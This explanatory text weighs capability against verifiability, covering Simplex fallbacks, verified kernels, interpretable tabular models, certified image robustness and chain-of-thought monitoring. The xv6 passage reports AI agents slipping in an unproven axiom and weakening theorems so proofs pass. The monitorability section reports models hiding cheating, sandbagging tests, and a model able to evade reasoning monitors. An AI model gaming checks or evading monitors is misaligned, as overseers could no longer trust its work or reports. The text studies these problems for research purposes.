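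A verified component can limit some kinds of harm from a language-model agent but not others. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, and adds a sandbox for unverified programs. The sandbox blocks requests to open or delete files, create directories or stop other programs. The proof shows that a program inside it can't change any file, except through files or channels that were already open when it started. This holds for any program, so it would hold for an AI agent's. But the proof doesn't limit what the program displays, so the program could still trick the user with a fake command prompt. A rule against that would need an exact definition of deception, which nobody has.

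The simple parts also need protection from the complex one. If they share a computer, a faulty neural network could overwrite the switch's memory or use up the processor time the switch needs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the guarantee fails if the switch or the fallback doesn't run correctly.

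An operating system can enforce this separation. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes an unmanned Boeing helicopter whose mission computer ran on seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and devices). Flight planning ran alongside an unverified Linux system. Professional attackers who started with full control of the Linux system couldn't break out of it to affect the rest of the aircraft. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the project's vehicles.

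Proving each component safe separately also may not show that the whole system is safe. The car's proof assumed that the obstacle doesn't move. If two such cars drive towards each other at 20 m/s, they together need 100 metres to stop, but each switch triggers only when the gap falls to 53 metres, so they crash even though both switches work as designed. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this with contracts, which state what each component assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Someone then has to prove that the components' guarantees together justify all their assumptions.

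### Run-time assurance and shields

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, applies it to any "complex function" that hasn't gone through the usual certification process, such as a machine-learning autopilot. Four other parts do have to meet the required level of assurance:

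1. An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency.
2. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both.
3. A recovery function keeps the aircraft safe if something goes wrong.
4. A switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function.

The monitor acts at a threshold that leaves some margin before the real safety limit, like the 53 metres in the car example. The system is covered only in conditions where both the monitor and the recovery function work. If each works in 95% of conditions, the two together may cover as little as 90%. ASTM expects that owners can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. When ASTM wrote the standard, however, aviation regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

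For learned controllers, researchers often build the switch as a shield, which checks each action the controller proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. The decision tree for the water tank, which provably keeps the level between 2 and 9 when leaks or rain change it by up to 1 per step, can serve as a fallback for a neural network. The shield allows any action that leaves the tree able to keep the level in that range. If the level is 5 and the network proposes adding 3, the next level will be between 7 and 9, so the shield allows it. If the network proposes adding 4, the level could reach 10, so the shield uses the tree's action instead, which is to do nothing.

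*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the fallback only needs to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to do the main controller's job. It may not even need a proof of its own, because a program can check its plans while the system runs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the program predicts before each step what would happen if the system took the proposed action and then followed the fallback's plan. If the predicted outcome is safe, the system takes the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, this prevented all collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

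This approach works only if the prediction is correct and arrives in time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies a similar check to driving. The program calculates every position the car could soon reach and hands over control if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

This protection leads to needless interventions. In the water tank, if leaks and rain are equally likely, adding 4 would have left the level at 9 or below half the time. To keep the car safe on wet roads, an engineer has to plan for braking at 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 90 metres instead of 50. A car that can see only 50 metres ahead has to slow to 14.6 m/s, even on a dry road, where the lower speed is unnecessary.

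False alarms are another drawback. If sensor noise causes a false alarm in one check in a million, a switch that checks ten times a second will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Sudden braking can itself cause a crash, so the engineer can't just make the switch as cautious as possible.

### What a software proof used to cost

Someone still has to verify the simple parts and the operating system that protects them. For the seL4 kernel, whose proofs were written by people, design, programming and verification took about 25 person-years in all. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, of which the original proof covered 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) counts 11 person-years for the 165,000 handwritten lines of seL4's own proof, because much of the other work went into tools that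 later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that verified software costs about five times as much as software built with ordinary good-quality engineering.

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to predict how much work verification takes. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results) with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large projects. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of different definitions it depends on. The length of the proof grew roughly with the square of that number. If a statement that depends on 100 definitions takes 200 lines to prove, one that depends on 1,000 would take about 20,000.

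Klein and colleagues found that working time grew in proportion to the length of the proof, and that the specification (the exact statement of what the code should do) grew in proportion to the code. Together with the finding that proof length grows with the square of the statement's size, these results suggest that twice as much code takes four times as much work to verify. But the three studies measured different things, and the relationship between statement size and proof length was much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that the proof never used. In a wider study, that relationship held for only about 50 of 200 collections of proofs, though it fitted those on software best.

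If the work does grow with the square of the specification, a fallback with a specification a tenth as long takes a hundredth of the work. Dividing a system into ten equal, independent parts would cut the total work to a tenth, because each of the ten parts would take a hundredth. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* makes this argument but warns that the parts' specifications will probably add up to more than the original, and that someone must also prove that the parts work together. It also says splitting is unlikely to help with seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else.

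The length of the statement to be proved matters more here than the length of the code. Proving that a sorting program's output is in order is easier than proving that it also contains the original items, each as often as before. A program that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies the easier statement but is useless. Sha's sorting system guarantees the harder property with little proof effort, because the fast program can only swap items.

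### Proofs written by AI agents

*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* predicted in April 2025 that nothing comparable to seL4 would be verified at much lower cost any time soon. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two language models failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4. By October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a machine-checked proof for the whole xv6 kernel, and AI agents had written nearly all of the proof.

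| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Written proof | 165,000 lines, by people | 1.27 million lines, by AI agents |
| Human time | 11 person-years | 102 days, two researchers |

Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, they spent just over half a person-year, about a twentieth of the time for seL4. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, plus the rental of some computers. The agents' proof is several times longer than seL4's, so a proof's length is no longer a good guide to how many hours people spent on it.

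The xv6 kernel is harder to verify than seL4 in some ways, because it runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system. But its proof doesn't show that one program can't spy on another, which the seL4 team later proved for their kernel. It also doesn't show that the system ever produces output, only that any output it does produce is allowed.

Changing verified software now takes less work too. When the seL4 team changed less than 5% of the code to add one feature, redoing the proof took about a person-year. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an agent to update their proof for 26 new versions of xv6, and a typical update took 35 minutes and two prompts. Most of these updates were small, but one that added a check to the code took 12 hours.

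Other projects report similar speeds. In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher directed agents that took four weeks to write and verify a compiler that translates programs into machine code as they run, along with the libraries it needs. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person working evenings and weekends took five weeks to produce a partly or fully verified system, from the application down to a chip design. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents can do better than specialised proof-search systems.

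A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't confirm that the theorem is the one people need. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a theorem about recovery after power cuts that was empty because it assumed every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. Another time, an agent that was stuck on a proof added the missing claim as an axiom, which an automatically generated list of axioms exposed. The agent had been stuck because of a bug in the kernel.

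In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote verified security software that still had some faults after the proof, including an encoder that worked for only one of its settings. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) finds that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove if that gets the proof accepted, and concludes that human experts should check the statements. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also recommends that people concentrate on the specifications, which it protects from changes by the agents.

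Checking the statement is much less work than reading the proof, but the work still grows with the system. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. These definitions can also be wrong. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the hardware with a real circuit board and two simulated machines, they found 35 differences. For example, the disk in the model always handled requests in order, but the simulated disk didn't.

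The agents also needed people to divide up the problem. Their first proofs about the file system described individual bytes on the disk and became too complicated to finish. The researchers made the agents add separate descriptions of files and directories, and a strict boundary around the part that writes changes to the disk. In all, the researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words. So an owner has much less reason than before to keep verified software short, but still needs clear boundaries between its parts and statements that people can check.

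If proofs took less work, a Simplex system might also give up less performance, because engineers could verify a more capable fallback. Sha points out that replacing the slow sorting program with a faster verified one raises the speed the system can guarantee. For the car, a fallback that can steer 3 metres sideways as well as brake needs only about 41 metres at 20 m/s, if the tyres can provide 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so the switch could wait longer before handing over control. But the engineer would then have to state the assumption that the next lane is clear, and the sensors would have to confirm it.

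## What simpler models cost in performance

A capability tax is the performance or extra computation an owner gives up to have a system that is easier to verify. A car that brakes for obstacles that turn out to be harmless, for example, gives up performance. The tax in performance is the gap between the best model anyone can build with a given amount of computation and the best one that also meets the auditor's requirements. The tax in computation is how much more computation a model that meets those requirements needs to reach a given level of performance. For Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, it is a factor of 100 to 1,000. If no easily verified model can reach the required level with any amount of computation, the tax in computation is infinite, and the owner has to accept a worse model or go without the guarantee.

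### Tables of data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin argues that logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well as neural networks and boosted trees on well-prepared tabular data with meaningful features.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules, based on age and criminal record, is equally accurate. The three-rule model also requires fewer entries, so clerical mistakes are less likely. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 10% of forms with ten.

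Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is another example. It used trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But the team could read the models, which helped them find problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

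These are two cases, and Rudin chose them. Semenova and colleagues looked for a general reason why accurate simple models should exist. They define the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes, as all the models in a family F that fit the training data almost as well as the best one:

$$\{f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

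Here $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error and θ is the tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to this set.

The more good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a family of 100,000 models and a smaller family drawn from it at random, which counts as simpler only because it has fewer members. If 1% of the models in the larger family are good, a random selection of 526 is more than 99% likely to include at least one. If only 0.1% are good, the selection has to include 5,156 models to be that likely to contain one.

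Real scorecards are not a random selection from a larger family, so the theory also needs a more realistic condition. Suppose every complex model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions, and small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in the error. A large enough Rashomon set must then contain a simple model. The Rashomon set here is the set of models that do well on the whole population, and nobody can measure that set. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest an indirect sign. If several very different algorithms do about equally well on the same data, a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

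They also measured how the ratio changes as a family of models grows, for example when decision trees are allowed to be deeper. On all 52 data sets they tried, extra complexity at first reduced the error while the ratio stayed about the same or rose. Eventually the error stopped falling and the ratio dropped, because further complexity added many more bad models and hardly any better ones.

Unpredictable outcomes favour simple models too, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Part of the reason is arithmetic. If chance reverses a share ρ of all outcomes, a model that would otherwise err at rate e errs at rate

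$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

Suppose one model would wrongly predict whether a borrower will repay in 5% of cases and another in 10%, but unforeseeable events then make 30% of borrowers do the opposite of what they otherwise would have done. The error rates become 32% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to two. Loan defaults depend heavily on such events, which may be why scorecards have done well in lending for so long.

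### What current benchmarks show

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, an ongoing comparison of models on tabular data. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. TabArena ranks models by Elo score, as in chess. A standard random forest scores 1,000, and a model should beat one that scores 400 points lower on about 91% of data sets.

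The table shows results from late October 2026 that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabAbax*. The last column is the average percentage by which the error would fall if the owner switched to the best method for each data set.

| Model | Elo, all data sets | Elo, classification | Elo, predicting a number | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |
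| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,514 | 17.1% |
| Foundation model (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |

The explainable boosting machine, with its readable curves, should beat LightGBM on about 29% of the data sets. A linear model should beat LightGBM on only 8%. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a newer type that is trained in advance on many other tables and then predicts new cases from labelled examples in the owner's data, without further training. An explainable boosting machine should beat it on fewer than 2% of data sets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives nearly the same scores as Cheng and colleagues for the foundation models that appear in both reports.

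Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so it can make a small difference in performance look large. Suppose the lender measures how often a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, and the explainable boosting machine gets 80% of such pairs right. If the lender's data are typical of TabArena's classification tasks, the linear model would get roughly 77% right, LightGBM 80.7% and Kumo-Tabular 83.5%. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were among the strongest methods for tables in 2018, if the readable model can use curves as well as straight lines. The gap is larger between readable models and the newest foundation models.

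The true loss in performance for a model that someone can read in full is probably a little larger than these figures, because even the linear and additive entries combine several fitted models. TabArena also has no entry for single small trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such trees tend to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the training data, and grow large and cumbersome when there are many features.

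On the other hand, TabArena includes only data for which a random split into training and test cases makes sense, whereas a lender trains a model on past loans and uses it to predict future ones. BeyondArena, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used, has 142 data sets, some of which test a model on later cases or on new groups. Its scores imply that a linear model beats LightGBM on about 25% of classification data sets, compared with 12% on TabArena. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so testing on later cases may not explain the gap. Neither benchmark can test Rudin's point about the electrical grid, because nobody improves the benchmark data after reading the models.

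An owner may be able to get part of a foundation model's accuracy from a more readable model. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions on the whole data set. For each new applicant, the foundation model then selects similar past cases, and a second linear model corrects the first one's errors on those cases. The two linear models add up to a single set of weights that produces the decision and explains it. Across 386 evaluations on classification data, this method did 1.1 percentage points worse than its foundation model, and it beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, in 266 of them.

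But every applicant gets different weights, so an auditor can follow each decision but can't predict the next. The weights also don't show why the foundation model treated certain past cases as similar. To prove something about every possible applicant, the auditor would still have to analyse the foundation model.

### Photographs

Image classifiers simple enough to check by reading are rarely accurate enough to use. A linear model that works directly on pixel values gets about 40% of pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, while the best ordinary neural networks get more than 99%. Owners who want guarantees usually choose a neural network restricted so that a program can prove that its answers are stable.

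Researchers report two figures for such a network. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a set limit would alter the answer. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 2/255 or 8/255 for each pixel value, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

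Others measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding the squares and taking the square root. A picture in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so a limit of 0.75 covers every change of up to about 3.5/255 per value, and a limit of 2.0 covers every change of up to about 9/255. Both also cover larger changes to just a few values. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports these results for its method, HyCAS:

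| Requirement | CIFAR-10 pictures that meet it |
|---|---|
| Right on the unaltered picture | 85.4% |
| Right, with proof for changes of up to 0.75 | 44.3% |
| Right, with proof for changes of up to 2.0 | at most 12.5% |

Only part of this difference is a loss from switching models. An owner who replaces the best ordinary network with HyCAS loses about 14 percentage points of standard accuracy. The ordinary network wasn't built for proofs, so it has little or no certified accuracy to lose. The gap between 85.4% and 44.3% includes pictures on which a small change does fool the network, and others on which the answer is stable but the method can't prove it.

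Methods designed for one kind of change can certify more pictures. For changes of up to 8/255 per value, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders. These build the network so that its scores can't change faster than the pixels do. Suppose a network scores a picture 0.50 for "cat" and 0.42 for "dog", and no score can move by more than the largest change in any pixel value. A change of 8/255, or about 0.031, can at most lower "cat" to 0.469 and raise "dog" to 0.451, so the answer stays the same. The proof takes one run of the network and a subtraction. However, the same limit on the scores prevents the network from learning sharp distinctions between similar pictures.

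Randomised smoothing, another common approach, shifts more of the tax to computation. A program adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer comes up with probability p, no change smaller than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a guarantee for changes of up to 0.75 requires the winning answer to come up at least 93.3% of the time. A guarantee up to 2.0 requires 99.997%, and to establish that with 95% confidence, the program needs about 95,000 runs on a single picture without one dissenting answer.

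Some methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), which takes even more computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports an alternative that is 9 to 12 times faster, but the methods with diffusion models still certify more on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### Language

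No scorecard, small tree or additive model can hold a conversation, summarise a contract or write a program. An owner who wants to automate these tasks has to use a model that nobody can read in full. But some language models are easier to supervise than others, because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor, usually another language model, can use a model's chain of thought to predict its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions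 and answers.

OpenAI trained a series of models to find out whether size matters. The largest used about 100 times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest, and all of them then received the same further training in mathematics, science and programming. Each model can reason briefly or at length, and is more capable when it reasons longer. OpenAI could therefore compare a large model that reasons briefly with a small one that reasons at length and does about equally well on standard tests.

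The smaller model, which is simpler in the sense of having fewer parameters, was generally easier to monitor, meaning that its behaviour was easier to predict from its written reasoning. A likely reason is that a large model can do more reasoning internally for each word it writes, so less of that reasoning appears in the text. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation that the smaller model's longer reasoning requires and its slightly lower capability compared with the large model given the same computation.

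OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The comparison also used an early version of the score. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found that some experiments had counted cases in which a planted hint seemed to change a model's behaviour only by chance. In one test of deliberate underperformance, this had produced a false drop in monitorability. They now use some of the samples to decide whether a case counts and the rest to calculate its score.

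Less capable models aren't reliably easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between capability and monitorability in small open models, and its direction varied between tasks. In a 4-billion-parameter model, for instance, greater capability went with lower monitorability in mathematics but higher in programming.

An owner who relies on monitoring a model's reasoning might have to stay with a less capable model. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the final stage of training, at the scale it then used, did not seem to make its models much harder to monitor. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. At most answer lengths, Astra's score is significantly lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6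 Sol. OpenAI adds that Astra can evade monitors of its reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers tell it to, but that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Further training may reduce the loss in performance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first trained an open model to keep its reasoning short, which saves computation. On a set of hard science questions, a language-model judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded the model when its reasoning made the answer that followed much more predictable than other chains of thought for the same question did. They also penalized it for changing what a given piece of reasoning leads to, so that it couldn't easily develop a private code.

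This recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, the method recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings. In another experiment, the researchers applied the same training to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1% to 37%. It also raised the share of honest, correct solutions from 11% to 49%, so performance improved in this case.

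### When the tax is worth paying

Suppose an owner has to choose between two models. The complex one has had no disasters in 30,000 tests, which puts its disaster rate below about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The simple one comes with a proof that it never causes a disaster, but it makes two more ordinary errors per 100 decisions. In general, if Δ is the number of extra ordinary errors per decision, p is the complex model's disaster rate, and an ordinary error costs c and a disaster D, the simple model is cheaper when

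$$pD > \Delta c, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{D}{c} > \frac{\Delta}{p}$$

With Δ = 0.02 and p = 1/10,000, a disaster has to be worse than 200 ordinary errors for the simple model to be the better choice. If a lender makes 1,000 decisions a day, the simple model would make 20 more ordinary errors a day than the complex model. The complex model would cause one disaster every ten days on average, and the simple model would make 200 more ordinary errors in that time.

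| Tests without a disaster | Upper limit on the disaster rate (95% confidence) | Ordinary errors that a disaster must outweigh at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 20,000 |

These rates are upper limits, and the real rate may be much lower. After 30,000 clean tests, an observer who starts with no opinion, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, would estimate it at about 1 in 30,000. At that rate, the two models break even when a disaster is as bad as 600 ordinary errors, rather than 200. If a disaster is 150 times as bad as an ordinary error, the complex model is the better choice at any rate below the limit. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the complex model is better only if the rate is below 1 in 50,000, and the owner would need about 150,000 clean tests to show that.

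If the simple model makes fewer extra errors, the break-even point falls in proportion. At 1.1 extra errors per 100 decisions, the simple model breaks even when a disaster is as bad as 110 ordinary errors. A verified guard around the complex model may be better than either model alone. If the guard prevents every disaster and adds one error per 100 decisions, it gives the same protection as the simple model with half as many extra errors.

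The calculation assumes that disasters happen at random. An attacker who knows what triggers a disaster can cause one at will, however low the rate in testing. The average rate can also understate the risk if disasters come in clusters, because a lender that could survive one a month for ten years might not survive 120 in a day. Both problems are reasons to prefer the model with the proof, as long as the proof covers the disasters that matter.

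### Rules on explanation

Owners can't always choose a model on cost alone. The main laws on automated lending require explanations, which are easier to give with some models than with others, though they don't require the model itself to be simple.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. A lender with a scorecard can list the questions on which the applicant lost the most points, while one with a neural network has to estimate which inputs mattered. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that handing over a complex formula doesn't satisfy this right. It suggested that telling people how far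 different data about them would have changed the result might be enough. A model's owner can work that out for a neural network as well as for a scorecard. The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, to be transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret the output.

Rudin objects that explanations of a black box can be false. An explanation that matches the model's decisions 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and even one that always matches can use different inputs from the model. Rudin therefore proposes a stricter rule, that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

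That rule would be hard to enforce. Finding the best scorecard or rule list is NP-hard in general, so an owner who searches and finds nothing can't easily show that no good one exists. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as equal performance. On TabArena, the difference between explainable boosting machines and boosted trees might fall within a reasonable tolerance, but the difference from the best foundation models might not. Companies have little reason to search because, as Rudin points out, a firm that charges per prediction could lose its profits if a few published rules worked well enough.

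If a regulator required readable models even where they perform worse, the public would bear some of the harm from the extra errors. Two more errors per 100 decisions would mean 20,000 more wrong decisions per million applicants. Readability might not improve checking much, since people who saw a model's formula in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments were no better at correcting its large mistakes. A regulator could instead specify the required properties, such as a maximum parity gap or no refusals caused by a higher income, and let the owner use any model with adequate evidence that it meets them. The regulator would then have the difficult job of writing down every property that matters.
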